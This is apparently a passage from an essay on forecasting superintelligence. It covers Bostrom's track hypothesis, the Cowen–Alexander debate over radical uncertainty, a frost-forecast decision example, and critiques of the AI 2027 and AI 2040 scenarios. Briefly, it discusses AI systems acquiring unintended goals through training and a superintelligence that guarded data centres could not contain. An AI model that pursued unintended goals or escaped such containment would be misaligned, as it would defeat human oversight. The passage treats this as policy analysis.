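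Bostrom called the resulting idea the *track hypothesis*. When the first superintelligence appears, the most influential people will probably hold one of a fairly small number of values. For each value, some state of the world contains as much as possible of what the people who hold it care about. Once events are on the track toward one of these states, they continue until they reach it. If the builders cared only about pleasure, for example, the superintelligence would gradually rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure. This is an outcome prediction, and Bostrom admitted that it might be vague, because nobody knows what that arrangement would look like or what it would be like to live in it.

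The hypothesis depends on the system getting the values its builders intended. Many different goals can fit the same training, so a system could end up with a strange goal without anyone making an unusual mistake. Bostrom thought a system would get unintended values only if someone made a serious mistake. He doubted that a superintelligence would want only to turn the universe into park benches, but only because he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. The hypothesis is still useful in a narrower way, because it replaces a question about a superintelligence with questions about its builders and their training methods, which researchers can study now.

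### Thinking ahead when there is no time later

Hanson's complaint that "unknowable" had become a mental block drew on the futurist Anders Sandberg. Sandberg thought the word made people feel helpless, and he compared its use to the way some believers end a discussion by calling something the will of God. The complaint is fair only because nobody has proved the strong unknowability claim. If someone had, discouraging forecasters would be as reasonable as discouraging people from designing perpetual-motion machines.

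Vinge thought speculation would be vital if the transition was slow, which he hoped for but did not expect. Yet a fast transition may be an even better reason to think ahead, because nobody will have time to do it later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could speed up research much more than it speeds up human thought or the work of parliaments, leaving people less time to make decisions. They illustrate this by imagining the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

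MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving these problems until superintelligent AI exists, even if it would be better than people at solving them. Some of the problems will arrive before any AI that people can trust with them, and some solutions work only in advance. In one of their examples, two countries with an equal chance of building superintelligence first might both sign an agreement to share power, but the winner would have much less reason to sign it afterwards.

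Their list of problems includes new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. Planning for these requires only rough predictions of what kinds of events will happen, not predictions of a superintelligence's decisions. But the list may be incomplete, and they expect some dangers to come from technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated.

### What a weak forecast is worth

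A poor forecast can still be worth having. Imagine 1,000 identical orchards on a spring night when each has an 8% chance of frost. Frost would destroy $100,000 worth of fruit in an orchard, and heating the orchard overnight would save all of it for $10,000. Without a forecast, the owners should not heat, because each would spend $10,000 to avoid an average loss of $8,000.

Now suppose that a forecaster gives each owner a separate prediction, and is right 60% of the time whether or not frost is coming.

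| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster warns of frost | 48 orchards | 368 orchards |
| Forecaster gives no warning | 32 orchards | 552 orchards |

If the owners heat only when warned, 416 of them pay $10,000 each and 32 of the others lose their fruit. The total cost is $7.36 million, or $7,360 per owner, so the forecast saves each owner $640 on average. This weak forecast saves money even though always predicting "no frost" would be right 92% of the time. The chance of frost is about 11.5% after a warning, compared with 8% overall, and heating is worth the money when the chance is above 10%.

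If the chance of frost were 50%, the same forecast would be worth nothing. The owners would heat without it, and they should still heat after a forecast of no frost, because the chance of frost would still be 40%. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time can improve the owners' decisions only if the initial chance of frost is between about 7% and 14%. For a forecaster who is right 90% of the time, the range is about 1% to 50%.

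The example also supports the sceptics in one respect. If the forecaster were only guessing, and so right 50% of the time, orchard owners who trusted the warnings would lose $9,000 each on average, $1,000 more than if they had ignored them. The forecaster must be right at least 56% of the time to be worth following in this example. Owners can check this by counting how many past warnings were right. Nobody can do that for forecasts about superintelligence, so people could easily mistake a guesser for someone with a little skill.

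The example also assumes that the owners know the initial chance of frost. Much of the argument about AI concerns what to believe when nobody knows the initial probability.

### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. He said people had been no better at predicting the effects of fire or fossil fuels. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including human extinction. He particularly distrusted long arguments for doom. He expected people to become more pessimistic the longer they argued, because destruction is easy to describe and it is hard to explain how a whole society will hold together.

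Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander could not work out the best version of the argument, so he answered three possible versions.

One argument is that almost nothing has ever threatened to kill everyone, so AI probably won't either. Alexander asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. No past case is similar enough to give a probability. For AI, the estimate depends on which past cases one counts. None of about a hundred major inventions wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But a more intelligent human species has appeared about a dozen times and, he wrote, the earlier one always died out, which suggests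 a risk near 100%.

Another version gives extinction a probability of 1% because it is only one of perhaps 100 possible outcomes. But anyone could make the danger look as small as they liked by thinking of more harmless outcomes, such as the aliens wanting to study people, sell them something or convert them to a religion. The last version treats anything unproven as having no chance of happening. Alexander compared this to the early days of COVID-19, when some doctors told people there was no evidence the virus could spread between humans.

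Alexander estimated the risk at 33%. He added that someone who is totally uncertain whether a statement is true should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same problem as counting scenarios. If the aliens will destroy humanity, help it or ignore it, the three possibilities cannot each have a probability of 50%. Complete ignorance is therefore no more a reason to choose 50% than 1%, and both sides need evidence about AI.

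Alexander's reply also misses part of Cowen's argument. Cowen supported AI safety research and had funded some of it through his grant programme, so he was not telling people to do nothing. He also argued that nobody could choose to keep the world as it was, because the long period without radical technological change was ending anyway. On this view, uncertainty about AI is not a reason to stop developing it, since the results of stopping are uncertain too.

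But Cowen was not agnostic about everything. He expected AI's good effects to outweigh the bad considerably, and thought AI might help the United States stay dominant for longer. He could not have foreseen these effects if nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of a radical technology.

In April 2023, Cowen asked on Marginal Revolution for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk of catastrophe was high. He thought someone should be able to produce one if the risk was really 99%, 80% or even 30%, and he had never seen Alexander point to such a paper. Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that AI safety researchers had written too few formal papers, but doubted that a model would help much. He wanted to show that the danger was credible, and thought most people who accepted that would make further research a priority whether they put the risk at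 10% or 90%.

As in the orchard calculation, finding out which of two probabilities is right has no practical value if both lead to the same decision. Ngo's argument works well for research, which is cheap compared with the harm. It works less well for a long pause in AI development, which could be very expensive. Whether the pause is worthwhile might well depend on whether the probability is 10% or 90%.

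### Nine steps and a story

In his March post, Cowen made fun of nine-part arguments for AI risk, and the arithmetic partly supports him. If each part has an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all nine are right is 13%. At 90% each, the chance is 39%. A detailed scenario contains far more than nine claims, and thirty claims at 90% each have about a 4% chance of all coming true.

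However, a scenario's ending may not need all of its steps. If only three of the nine matter and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 51%, and the same ending might also come about in other ways. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, defended predictions of catastrophe on these grounds, arguing that once the most powerful intelligence is no longer human, most outcomes are very bad by his values, so a critic could reject many of the detailed assumptions without changing the conclusion. This is a good answer to the arithmetic, but the claim about "most outcomes" also needs a defence because, as Alexander had just explained, counting possible outcomes does not give their probabilities.

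Scenario writers also reply that a story is useful for finding mistakes even if it never comes true. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the AI Futures Project's own work. The project's writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. While writing the story, they realised that each country would need technology to check the other's compliance, and that much of it didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their policy priorities. Someone who had only recommended an international agreement might never have noticed the problem.

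A story can also convince people of more than its evidence supports. One cause is what psychologists call the *simulation heuristic*, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it is easy to imagine. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, discussed *AI 2027* with her interviewer, Jessica Dai. Huang found it hard to connect particular claims in the story to particular research. She also objected that *AI 2027* described one path through a very uncertain future and pointed to the uncertainty when challenged, after readers had already fixed on that path. Dai had learned in school debating competitions to build carefully researched chains of events in which passing a law led to human extinction. The other team would have an equally well-researched chain leading from not passing the law to extinction.

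The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. A story has to choose one path, and a sentence such as "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would be awkward to read. So the group puts its uncertainty in footnotes and supplements, and it plans to write scenarios with different starting points. It argues that abstract proposals hide even more confusion. Alexander has said that *AI 2027* was partly meant to be detailed enough that people who disagreed would write their own version. At least one critic, Lunt, decided that the scenario was far off and published rival forecasts in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Most readers will not go to that trouble, and the story is most likely to mislead those readers.

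### Forecasts that change what happens

Heating an orchard doesn't change whether frost comes, but a forecast about AI can change what happens, because its readers include some of the people who will decide it. If enough investors expect a technology to win, for example, they put so much money into it that it does. Huang called trying to predict AI's outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought *AI 2027* made a dangerous future look inevitable and left readers feeling that it would just happen to them.

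Kokotajlo answered her online. According to Huang, he did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy either, but he doubted that *AI 2027* would have that much influence. His group planned to publish recommendations later, and thought people would understand them better once they had seen where events were heading. He also preferred a broad public discussion to persuading a few powerful people in private, because he did not think anyone in charge had the situation under control. Huang replied that he probably underestimated his influence, and asked why the group had not waited and published everything together.

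*AI 2027* has probably had some influence, since Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*. But the direction of that influence is unclear. A frightening forecast might make governments race to build AI first or cooperate to slow down. If they slowed down because of the forecast, it would turn out to be wrong, and anyone grading it later would have to take its effect into account.

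Huang sees more value in predicting narrow, well-defined events such as elections. She would like AI forecasts to explain what causes what, so that readers can see where they could make a difference.

The economist and AI researcher Matthew Barnett has a more basic objection to detailed scenarios. He pictures the future as a cloud of possibilities that gets harder to map the further ahead he looks, and he worries that writing out one path in detail would make him seem confident in it. Kokotajlo replied that he sees the future in much the same way but still loves writing scenarios. Another participant argued that people often reason better about a specific story, and that if Barnett described how he expected events to go, others could find exactly where they disagreed. Both replies are reasonable, but they defend scenarios as a way to think, which is a more modest purpose than prediction.

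*What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's successful 2021 scenario, stopped before its story was finished. He has said that its success inspired *AI 2027*, which he saw as partly keeping a promise to finish the story. The earlier scenario's record gives him some credibility about the next few years of AI development, but that story ended before AI systems became far more capable than people.

### Alternatives to a single forecast

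The simplest alternative is to give a range, as Cotra did with time horizons. A range shows how uncertain the forecaster is, and people can score it later. Ranges work well for quantities and dates, but forecasters cannot easily give one for an event they have not thought of.

Governments often prefer a set of scenarios to a forecast. In June 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five ways that AI could develop by 2030. Each scenario combines six important and uncertain factors in a different way. The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test a policy in each one. They also overlap, because GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of all five. It would therefore make no sense to give them probabilities that add up to 100%.

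Even a good set of scenarios covers only a few possibilities. If each of the six factors could turn out in two ways, there would be 64 combinations, and five scenarios would cover fewer than a tenth of them. The sceptics' second step also applies, since the set contains only futures that somebody thought of. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, also has five scenarios, ranging from a slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. The Centre recommends combining such exercises with specific numerical projections. Similarly, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, presents scenarios as an addition to forecasting.

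Forecasters can also name warning signs, which people can look for without knowing when they will appear. In 1998 Vinge compared the path to superhuman AI with a future in which software becomes too complicated to improve. He would bet on stagnation if programmers kept to the traditional method of fixing every step in advance, and on superhuman AI if the most powerful systems started to resemble animals more than machines. He thought this might become clear in ten or fifteen years. It took slightly longer, but developers now train their most powerful systems and then run experiments to find out how they behave. Another of his signs was lasting unemployment caused by technology, as opposed to workers moving to new industries. Signs like these show roughly which future is coming, but not what a superhuman system will do.

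Finally, planners can look for policies that work reasonably well in many different futures. Suppose that a strict plan gains 100 if AI advances quickly and loses 60 if it advances slowly, while a flexible plan gains 50 in the first case and loses 5 in the second. The strict plan is better on average only if the chance of rapid progress is above about 52%. Planners who are sure the chance is between 10% and 40% can choose the flexible plan without agreeing on a number. But they still need a forecast good enough to rule out a 60% chance of rapid progress, and an understanding of how each plan would work in each future.

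### *AI 2040*

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published the recommendations that Kokotajlo had promised. *AI 2040* is another detailed scenario, but it calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the scenario has the American government always choose wisely, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. He describes the plan as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes something else, people can ask whether it would lead to a better outcome.

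Recommending a plan avoids some of the objections to *AI 2027*. The plan doesn't present the good outcome as inevitable, and it shows which decisions would bring that outcome about. Recommending it doesn't require believing that governments will follow it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Alexander hopes that a crisis will make governments look for a plan, and that this one will be ready.

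But a recommendation depends on predictions too. *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the world's existing AI chips, and that a country that secretly kept the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. If it needed only three years, the agreement would fail long before 2040. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the story relies on political leaders accepting the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028. The commenter also thought a government that did accept it would probably take over the AI companies, which does not happen in the story. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what the plan would cost if AI progress were slower than *AI 2040* predicts.

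The plan also avoids some of the hardest predictions. In the mid-2030s, both countries stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and have them work on making more advanced AI safe. Alexander explains that this security would not hold a superintelligence, so nobody in the story builds one until researchers are confident they can trust it. Superintelligence arrives at the end, but the authors moved most of what it does next to an epilogue because they worried policymakers would find it too strange.
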